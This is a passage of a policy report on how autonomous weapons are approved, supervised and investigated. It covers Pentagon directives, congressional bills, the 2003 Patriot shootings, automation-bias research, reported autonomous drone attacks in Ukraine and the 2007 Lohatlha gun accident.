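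Those principles offer one argument for faster approval, which is that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as NDTV quotes them. A force that might need such weapons at short notice cannot spend years approving each one. The principles also acknowledge that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and they call for clear ethical guidelines but do not supply them.

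A more practical argument is that review can be too slow for the way drones change during a war. An enemy who learns to jam a drone's guidance may make it useless within weeks, and engineers then have to write new software. Under Directive 3000.09, a substantial change in either the algorithms or the expected countermeasures can require a new senior review. If the review takes six months, the enemy will have time to change its jamming several times. Meanwhile, soldiers would be using an approved drone that no longer works or going without one, and both can lead to deaths.

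The number of weapons awaiting approval will probably grow. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth, in a September memorandum on autonomous warfare, told the drone office to try out a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding. On 1 October the acting Army secretary ordered the Army to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and minefield-breaching machines so that they can be fielded by fiscal year 2028. Even officials who don't want to weaken the review would need more staff or a simpler procedure to keep up.

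Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. In a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he warned that an update that significantly reduced safeguards could lead to more deaths among American troops, allied forces and civilians. He doubted that the department could analyse these dangers properly in 90 days. He also pointed to the memorandum's stated aims of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI.

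Gallego's most original objection is that if an American robot killed civilians in an allied country, that country's government might withdraw permission for American forces to fly through its airspace. Those forces depend on other countries for such permission and for bases. An adversary could therefore gain a lot by tricking a hastily approved weapon into attacking the wrong people. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this risk, and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on such weapons, had its own staff for preventing and responding to civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June.

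His letter was about a revision that nobody outside the department had seen, so it cannot show that the new directive will be weaker. Some delays serve no purpose and could be removed without putting anyone at greater risk. But the letter identifies tests against an opponent who actively tries to deceive the weapon as the part of the process that most needs protecting. These tests are slow and expensive, which makes them an obvious thing to cut when there is a deadline. Just Security recommends updating the directive's definitions rather than overhauling them. This would be a good place to start, because clearer categories would save time without removing any tests.

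### Shorter reviews for counter-drone weapons

The department has already shortened approvals for systems that detect, jam or shoot down drones, through a memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. A spokesperson for the task force that coordinates this work said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

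The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* sets out the main changes. Once a service has reviewed a system's safety for a given configuration and use case, it may not repeat the review unless a material change has introduced a new risk. Lawyers should generally complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If an approving official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office, but the memorandum does not provide for automatic approval.

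ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must use approvals and test results from other services and federal agencies. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or conditional approval so that troops can use the equipment while others finish the paperwork.

Much of this is sensible. If the Army has thoroughly reviewed a drone jammer, the Air Force gains little by reviewing the identical jammer again. The 10 days also start only when the lawyers have the information they need, so a supplier with missing test data cannot just wait for the 10 days to pass.

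It can be hard to decide what has changed. A jammer that is safe at a desert base may interfere with aircraft if a unit sets it up beside a civilian airport. The equipment and its configuration are the same, and an official in a hurry could think the use case is the same too. Directive 3000.09 treats a change in the operating environment as a possible reason for more testing. The counter-drone memorandum would allow another safety review of the jammer only if somebody recognised the new location as a material change.

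The memorandum also changes the incentives of the people who approve equipment. An official who refuses a request must send the task force a signed explanation. Hegseth issued a corrected version on 5 November, and *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Published accounts mention no similar duty to explain an approval. An official with doubts may find it easier to approve the equipment than to defend a refusal. If the equipment later harms someone, refusals may be better documented than the reasons for approval.

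The corrected version also removed a deputy general counsel from the process. Under the earlier text, this lawyer was to help coordinate reviews before fielding, and the services were to submit their completed legal reviews through the same office. Those reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. The adviser who forwards the reviews now belongs to the organisation that is pressing for speed, though this does not show that legal scrutiny has weakened.

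These changes leave Directive 3000.09 in place. A supervised gun that protects a crewed base from drones was already exempt from senior review, and the memorandum speeds up the ordinary reviews it must still pass. Counter-drone weapons are an easier case than most because their intended targets have no people on board. A 10-day legal review would be much harder to defend for a new drone that hunts vehicles in a city.

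### What Congress has required

Congress has not so far put the directive's review process into law, but it requires the department to report any waiver of that process. The requirement is in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which is available in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws. The Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a successor to it. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the department expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

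Under Section 1061, the reports Congress already receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons must also cover legal reviews. The section does not give Congress a vote on waivers. A drone could go into combat and kill people weeks before the committees learned that no senior official had reviewed it.

The notice's usefulness also depends on the directive. If a new version exempted more kinds of weapon, the department would need fewer waivers and send fewer notices. Congress might then hear less about autonomous weapons even though forces were using more of them.

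The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would go much further. According to the Arms Control Association, it would write the existing review process into law, so the department could no longer remove it by reissuing a directive. The bill would also define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more fully. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it would have to record which targets it selected and why. Those records would help investigators determine whether the software or the operator had made a mistake.

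Most of this language comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also took substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The bill is also open to autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting.

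Testing may be the bill's weak point. The bill relies on the director of operational test and evaluation to ensure that weapons work against a realistic enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Section 917 would also create a command for robots and autonomous systems with its own authority to conduct operational tests. The command would then be testing weapons it needs for its own operations, which makes a well-funded outside tester more important.

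The House version would set up a programme to report and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate committee's bill would create a repository for weapon failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Either could help reviewers learn from one model's accidents before they approve another, if units report them.

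Neither bill is law. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version because of Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget, not because of the rules on autonomous weapons. The House passed its version on 22 July. *Defense Readout* (2026), a 17 November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that committee staff were negotiating a compromise that Congress might take up before the end of the year. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats will control both chambers from that date, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that would write the Senate's next version.

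## What can a commander or operator control while the robot is running?

After officials approve a robot, a commander decides for each mission where to send it, how long it may stay there, which kinds of target it may attack, and which rules of engagement apply (the orders on when and against whom troops may use force). After launch, a person may be able to approve an attack, veto one, abort one already under way, or recall the robot.

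Limits set before launch work without a radio link, as long as the software enforces them. But they depend on what the commander knew when she set them. If she tells a drone to attack trucks in a valley until noon, and refugees drive into the valley at eleven, her limits won't protect them.

An operator could save the people in the trucks only if the video showed clearly who they were, the operator noticed while the drone could still turn away, the command to stop got through, and the operator was allowed to give it. If only a distant headquarters can call off the attack, the operator may run out of time while asking for permission. An armed force can reduce this problem by letting anyone in the crew stop an attack while allowing only a commander to approve one.

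Someone also has to decide before launch what the robot will do if the link fails. It might fly home, circle until the link returns, or carry on. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from picking new targets after losing contact with its operator.

A lost link is also the clearest reason to prefer approval to a veto. A robot that needs approval for each attack does not fire when it receives no signal, but one that fires unless somebody objects will fire even when the link is jammed or the operator is distracted or asleep.

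### How long does an operator have to say no?

Suppose a drone fires 20 seconds after it detects a target unless its operator vetoes the attack. The picture takes one second to reach the operator, and the veto takes one second to get back. The operator needs six seconds to recognise what is on the screen. That leaves 20 − 2 − 6 = 12 seconds to decide. The figures are invented, but they show how transmission and recognition reduce the time available for a decision.

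Now suppose the same operator supervises three of these drones, and all three detect a target at the same moment. The operator looks at them one at a time and takes four seconds to decide about each.

| Drone | Operator starts looking | Operator recognises the target | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 second after detection | 7 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Second | 11 seconds | 17 seconds | 2 seconds |
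| Third | 21 seconds | Too late | None, because the drone fired at 20 seconds |

An operator formally supervises three drones. The operator needs four seconds to make a decision about the second drone but has only two, and the third fires before the operator has looked at its target.

This can happen even if alerts don't arrive at exactly the same time. If an operator supervises ten drones and each raises an alert at random about once every ten minutes, the chance that another alert will arrive during the ten seconds spent on the first is 14 percent. The chance is higher in battle because enemy vehicles tend to arrive together. Software that labels the target could shorten the six seconds of recognition, but the operator would then rely on the machine for the judgment that the veto was meant to check.

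A Ukrainian company, Aero Center, is developing an air defence system called ALITA in which two people would run 64 interceptor drones. According to РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, an operator would still give the final command to strike. If both people were too busy to give it, the interceptor would hold off, and a Russian drone might get through and kill people on the ground. But the interceptor would not hit the wrong aircraft because nobody had time to veto the strike. The greater danger is that two tired people would approve every strike the system proposed. ALITA is also meant to shoot down helicopters, which carry people and might be friendly.

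### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Even an operator with enough time can make a fatal mistake if the machine supplies the wrong information. The Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer tracks objects by radar, classifies them and identifies which ones to shoot down. The crew has to order each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires by itself unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three men aboard.

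The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 to 23 March. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

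A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. The board found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and taught them little about recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

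Many other things had gone wrong. The criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without any warning to the crew, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted method of identification. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to reach its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously" because it was cut off from the wider air defence network, but people still made the decision to fire.

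On 24 March, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked onto his aircraft. He fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

In the second fatal shooting, on 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes a crew that was ordered to make its launchers ready while the system was in automatic mode. The crew meant only to prepare, but the system fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the crew had the authority and the means to prevent the launch, but did not realise that readying the launchers would trigger it.

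In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also criticised the identification equipment and the poor exchange of information between units. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

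The board also noted that the Patriots rarely faced a real threat. They dealt with nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so more than 80 percent of its warnings would be wrong. Trusting each warning immediately makes sense during a heavy missile attack, but it is a poor habit when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

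The Army later changed the software that classifies targets and set up an advanced course for selected Patriot crews. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the shootings, thought this was not enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than operating a manual one, and that drills do not teach it. His argument is a persuasive explanation of why a crew with a minute to think could still do little more than confirm the computer's output.

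### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated it in a 1999 experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Half had a computer that warned them of most problems but missed some. Students with the computer responded correctly to 59 percent of the problems it missed, compared with 97 percent for students without it, because those without it had kept watching the gauges.

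In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a decision closer to a military one in two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. Each person briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of them again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave a random opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants usually changed their minds. They were right about 70 percent of the time before hearing from the robot and about 50 percent afterwards.

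This does not show that soldiers would do the same, because the participants had only a fading memory of a brief image and could not check the robot's opinion. Deferring to a competent adviser can be reasonable when you are nearly guessing. The experiment is more worrying for a commander who plans to use human approval as a safeguard against bad software, because approval adds little protection if the person cannot check the software's advice.

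Expertise does not remove the problem either. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with help from ChatGPT. All had 20 hours of training in using AI. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73 percent, while the others scored 85 percent. The doctors could ignore the advice, and they had 75 minutes for the six cases, far longer than an operator gets to veto a strike.

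But other experiments have found little or no automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands would follow the same prediction more readily if it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. They found no such effect in experiments with 605 and 904 people, or in a further one with 1,345 civil servants. The task was to assess teachers, not to respond to an incoming missile. Their comparison with human advice still matters, because an operator who defers to a computer might defer just as much to an intelligence officer, in which case replacing the computer with an officer would not help.

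*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could make operators trust AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

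People can make the same mistake without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks an AI that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped, but he wants a person to keep the final decision. His case supports both conclusions only if the AI's role is to raise doubts, because a system that agreed with the snipers would have made him more confident in the same wrong decision.

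### The test near Bakhmut

In the Patriot shootings, the crews could have intervened but did not realise they should. When a drone has no link to its operator, nobody can intervene. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had once tested such drones on Russian soldiers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) attributes the story to a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry.

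At an event organised by a Ukrainian embassy, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of Aero Center, described an attack by autonomous drones. In his account, reported in Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, which took about ten minutes. They then switched to "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their software recognised in a set area. The operators had no video and no way to intervene. Pilots later sent ordinary drones to look at the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

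The people who ran the test could therefore control only what they decided beforehand, including the area and what the software would recognise. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." That was a reasonable plan only if they were sure that no civilians or soldiers of their own were in the area or would enter it. Nobody would have been there to accept the surrender of a Russian soldier who tried to give himself up.

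The evidence for this is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that there is no recording of the attack and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. РБК-Україна adds that Aero Center had no connection with the test. If the later drones did film the bodies and the truck, the footage would show that soldiers had been killed there, but not that the earlier drones had killed them or that nobody else had died.

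The date is also a little odd. Kokhanovskyy placed the test two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in the summer of 2023, and by the middle of 2024 Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a smaller counterattack or misremembered the year. Neither would make the test unlikely, since Ukraine had the technology for such drones, but the claim depends almost entirely on his account.

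Kokhanovskyy said that nobody had used the technology on a large scale because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Major Danylo Polozhukhno told New Scientist that his unit, which was not involved in the test, always keeps an operator in the loop. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has described Ukrainian tests in occupied Crimea of AI that selects its own targets. No deaths from those tests had been reported as of August.

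### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for a Russian case is better, though most of it comes from Ukraine. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked petrol stations in the city of Zaporizhzhia. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reported that the regional administration had counted two dead and nine wounded by that evening. A third person later died. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

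In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team told him that Russian operators had sent the drone, a cheap winged model called a Molniya, towards a particular petrol station. Near the station, the drone was meant to pick its own exact target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall before it got there and exploded, killing the three people.

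The Ukrainian investigators found no antenna on the drone for communicating with an operator. They also said it had been flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. This is strong evidence that nobody was steering it by radio, but a drone that flew to preset coordinates would not need such an antenna either.

They also reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the modules were genuine. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The computer could have run image-recognition software on the drones, but students and start-ups also use it for harmless robots.

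The most important evidence was on the computer, which Ukrainian officials said was not encrypted. They said it held terrain images, which would have let the drone follow landmarks, and code showing which objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Only the code bears directly on whether the drone could choose a target, and nobody outside the Ukrainian investigation is publicly known to have examined it.

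The journalists photographed the modules inside two other drones that had failed to explode. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Outlook India (2026) reports no public Russian confirmation either.

Ukrainian officials had warned about these drones before anyone died, so Ukraine did not invent the story to explain these deaths. On 1 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, reported that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer had attacked a Ukrainian site (Главред's *Поганий знак": "Флеш" попередив про нові модифікації російських дронів*). He later said that Russia was using them widely in Zaporizhzhia (24 Канал's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*). Another recovered Molniya carried a different computer, a FlyCore FC-202 (Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii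 folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*), so Russia may have been trying more than one version.

It is likely that the drone had no operator after launch and could select a target within the petrol station. It is less clear whether its choice of target killed anyone, because it crashed on the way and the people who died were not its target. People had already chosen a petrol station in a city and trained the drone to look for tanks of explosive gas, which is easy to miss in headlines such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool".

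An operator with a working video link might have seen the wall, or Bubynets running. But a veto protects civilians only if the person holding it wants to protect them, and this operator would have been trying to blow up the petrol station.

Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* recommends continuous monitoring of adaptive weapons, reliable ways to deactivate them, and limits on where and when they can operate. Those limits would have worked for the drones in both Ukrainian cases, but monitoring and remote deactivation would not have, because the drones had no link to an operator. A link would give the enemy a signal to detect or jam, which is a large part of why Russia and Ukraine are trying to do without one.

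Engineers could still build safeguards into a drone, making it disarm itself after a set time, outside a set area, or when its camera detects people near the target. Kramer reports that some experts would even require weapons to carry AI, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. Such recognition could save lives if the software were good enough, but a commander would have to accept in advance that some drones would reach a target and then abort the attack.

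## Who stops and investigates a robot after it does harm?

The operator is usually the first person who can stop a robot from hurting people. Suppose a US Air Force crew flying a Reaper fires a missile at a truck and then sees children beside it. The missile follows a laser the crew aims, so for a few seconds they can still steer it into an empty field. If they are too late, the pilot breaks off the attack and reports it. The squadron commander can take the aircraft and its crew off missions the same day. The air component commander, the general who runs air operations for a combatant command, can halt similar strikes across the region.

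Whoever gives these orders doesn't need to know the cause first, but someone has to protect the evidence. After the Reaper lands, the maintenance group commander can impound it so that nobody repairs it, loads new software or alters its records before investigators arrive. If it crashes, a nearby Air Force base sends an interim safety board, a small team that guards the wreckage and collects recordings until a permanent board takes over. Some of the evidence may be on another continent, because the crew could have been flying it from Nevada.

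### How serious is it?

The wing's safety office reports the accident and grades it. The grades come from the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), which the Air Force applies through its own *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021). Under thresholds that took effect in October 2019, an accident that kills a service member or costs at least $2.5 million is Class A, the most serious. Class D, the lowest of the four main classes, starts at $25,000. The loss of a Reaper is automatically Class A, but the Air Force grades the loss of a drone under about 1,320 pounds by cost.

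This system suits crashes better than bad decisions. If a $2,000 drone picks a school bus as its target and misses, the damage may be too small for any of the four classes, although the fault is much more alarming than a Reaper's broken landing gear. The repository of near misses proposed in the Senate committee's defence bill would help with such cases. A separate Department of Defense instruction directs the services, when they set requirements for new aircraft, to plan for hazard-identification programmes, which look for signs of danger before an accident. For drones, this applies only to Group 3 and above, roughly those over 55 pounds, so it leaves out most of the small drones that armies now use in the largest numbers.

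If the fault could be in every machine of the type, someone has to consider suspending them all. For most Reapers this would be the head of Air Combat Command, advised by the programme office that manages the design. The grounding of the Osprey, a crewed aircraft, shows how this works. In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan, killing eight airmen. A week later the head of Air Force Special Operations Command ordered his Ospreys to stop flying. He could do this without waiting for anyone, but his authority covered only his own units. The same day Naval Air Systems Command, which manages the design for all the services that fly it, grounded every version across those services.

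### Why one accident gets several inquiries

A pilot who chose the wrong setting could help prevent the next accident by admitting it, but has good reason to keep quiet if the admission could end a career. The American services deal with this by holding separate inquiries. The table shows how they work in the Air Force.

| Inquiry | What it is for | Who orders it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
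| Safety investigation | Finding causes, to prevent another accident | The head of the major command, for Class A accidents | Commanders and safety officials |
| Accident investigation (legal) | Establishing facts for claims, discipline and the public | Usually the same commander | Families, Congress and the public |
| Command investigation | Finding out what happened and whether anyone was at fault | A commander responsible for the operation | That commander, who largely decides what to release |
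| Criminal investigation | Gathering evidence for a trial | The Air Force Office of Special Investigations | Commanders and prosecutors, then the public if there is a trial |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Deciding who was hurt and whether US forces probably did it | The combatant command | The command and the Pentagon, sometimes with a short public statement |

Safety investigators can promise a witness confidentiality. The services may not then use what the witness says to discipline anyone. If the investigators find signs of a crime, they normally stop and consult the commander's lawyer. The safety board gives the legal board the factual evidence, such as flight data and photographs, but not the confidential testimony. The legal board has to question the witnesses again, and they may say less.

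The U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2015), which a later instruction has replaced, applied two federal statutes to its legal accident investigation boards. One requires most members of a board to come from outside the chain of command of the unit that had the accident. The other bars the board's opinion about the cause from being used as evidence in a civil or criminal case over the accident. A family suing over a drone crash can read the board's opinion but must prove the cause with other evidence.

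Because safety investigations are secret, the public report may give a less complete explanation than the secret one. The Department of Defense has rules for sharing confidential safety information with contractors, so a drone's maker may learn things that the victims' families never do. The secrecy is still worth keeping for crews, who would otherwise have reason to hide their mistakes. It is much harder to justify for a robot's own data, because investigators don't need to promise confidentiality to get its logs.

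Relatives of those killed may learn much more than the public. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, the Army briefed at least three of the families in mid-November but did not publish its report, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes a document of nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them entirely blank. The readable parts do not recommend disciplining anyone.

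Not all of these inquiries apply to every incident. The Department of Defense instruction provides for both safety and legal investigations of friendly fire. But if a drone hits a house full of civilians exactly where its crew aimed it, nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. In practice, the military examines such a strike mainly through a command investigation and a civilian-harm assessment. Neither comes with the safety board's promise of confidentiality, and the command investigation's findings go to a commander whose own orders may be at issue.

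### What investigators need from the robot

Aviv Bar Zohar, a doctoral researcher who has proposed a framework for lawful autonomous weapons, asks what the last meaningful human decision was, what the weapon was permitted to do, and what it did. An investigator needs several kinds of record to answer these questions.

Suppose an autonomous drone destroys an ambulance. Its camera images show whether the markings were visible. If investigators know which software version the drone was using, engineers can rerun the same images through that version to see whether it repeats the mistake. The settings show whether the commander allowed attacks on vehicles in that area. A recording of the operator's screen and commands shows what warnings appeared and how the operator responded. The mission order should identify the person who made the last decision before the drone began operating without human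 control.

All these records also need a common clock. Suppose the operator's console shows an abort command at 14:00:03 and the drone's log shows that it fired at 14:00:05. If the two clocks agree, the drone fired after the command, and engineers should look for a fault in it. But if the drone's clock was running three seconds fast, it fired at 14:00:02, a second before the command, and they should ask why the operator had so little time.

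Missing records can also make it impossible to know how many robots to suspend. If nobody recorded the software version, investigators can't tell whether a recent update caused the attack, and the commander must decide whether to ground other drones without knowing if they are safe. Without a recording of the operator's screen, investigators can't tell whether the operator ignored a warning or never received one.

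Video was decisive in the investigation of an American Reaper strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who had no part in the strike, reviewed the footage and found that a child was visible about two minutes before the launch. Without the footage, Said would have had to rely on the memories of those involved, none of whom had noticed the child at the time. The Pentagon published a summary of his findings but classified the full report.

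Many newer drones will leave less evidence behind. A drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its own memory, so it would have to transmit its log beforehand, which it cannot do if it keeps radio silence to avoid jamming. After the Zaporizhzhia attack, Ukrainian officials could read the code they recovered because it was not encrypted. Western armies have good reasons to encrypt theirs, so investigators need a way to decrypt whatever survives.

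The supplier may hold the rest of the evidence. If only the supplier can read the logs, or only it has the training data, investigators must rely on a company with a financial interest in their conclusion. They may be able to prove that the drone mistook an ambulance for a truck but not find out whether the company had seen it do so before. A military service can avoid most of this problem if the original contract requires the supplier to provide the logs, the tools to read them and a copy of every software version, since the service will have much less bargaining power after an accident.

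### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at the Army's Combat Training Centre at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. People often cite the accident as an early killing by a robot. The official explanation is that a machine part broke, and people have since disputed whether that fully explains the accident.

Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota described the accident to Parliament (Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). Eight twin-barrelled 35mm guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, all facing the same way. Two days earlier, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble. The soldiers in the second battery were using live ammunition for the first time in the exercise, against ground targets up to two kilometres away. In electric mode, a computer keeps the moving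 barrels within set boundaries. On the day of the accident, the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the barrels and clamps them in place.

The gun at the far right jammed. Technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the line of other guns. Lekota said it killed nine people and injured 15.

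Even the number of shots is uncertain. An early press account, Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), reported that the gun fired hundreds of shells until it ran out, while an officer tried to stop it. The text of Lekota's statement gives 15 to 20 shots from one barrel in under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that Parliament heard of a burst lasting an eighth of a second. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reported that Lekota told Parliament the gun fired eight shells in two seconds. Guns of this type are rated at about 550 rounds a minute from each barrel, or roughly nine a second. At that rate, one barrel would need about two seconds to fire 15 to 20 shots and could fire only one or two in an eighth of a second. Eight shells in two seconds is possible. An automatic record of each shot would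 have established the number.

According to a government reply published by the People's Assembly, the defence force stopped firing all its 35mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause. The police investigated with forensic experts. The chief of the Army appointed a retired major general, Johan Jooste, to lead a board of inquiry, and the air defence artillery began its own investigation to assist him. The Labour Department also investigated. In December, the soldiers' union demanded that independent experts certify all similar weapons before anyone used them again (Sowetan (2007)).

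Lekota announced the board's findings on 25 January 2008. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that gun 124 had a broken connection between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun, and a lever that selects hand or motor power. Presumably, the lever's position no longer showed whether the motor was driving the gun. Technical experts also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. The manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure or explained how to correct it. The Army checked its 48 guns and found sheared pins in ten. It withdrew the guns, and the board recommended a redesign and new tests before the Army accepted them again.

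The board and the police both ruled out negligence and a software fault. Richard Young, an engineer and the head of a defence company, disagreed. Soon after the accident he told ITWeb that his company had worked on upgrades to the Army's air defence artillery in the 1990s, and that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. The testers had strung a rope between steel poles to hold the gun back, but it knocked the poles down. He had also heard that the original maker, Oerlikon, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa was under an arms embargo at the time, and Oerlikon took no part in the upgrade.

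After the findings came out, Young instead emphasised that the evidence suggested the gun had no end-stops in place. These physical barriers prevent the gun from turning beyond a safe arc and would have cut its power.

The sheared pins are good evidence for the board's explanation, and Young's memories of trials a decade earlier are weak evidence that software failed on a gun in manual mode. But his argument about the end-stops is compatible with the board's explanation. A broken part can explain why the gun turned, and missing end-stops would explain why it could turn far enough to hit the other crews. If somebody should have fitted them, mechanical failure and negligence both contributed. Press accounts of the findings do not explain whether the repair a few moments earlier also contributed.

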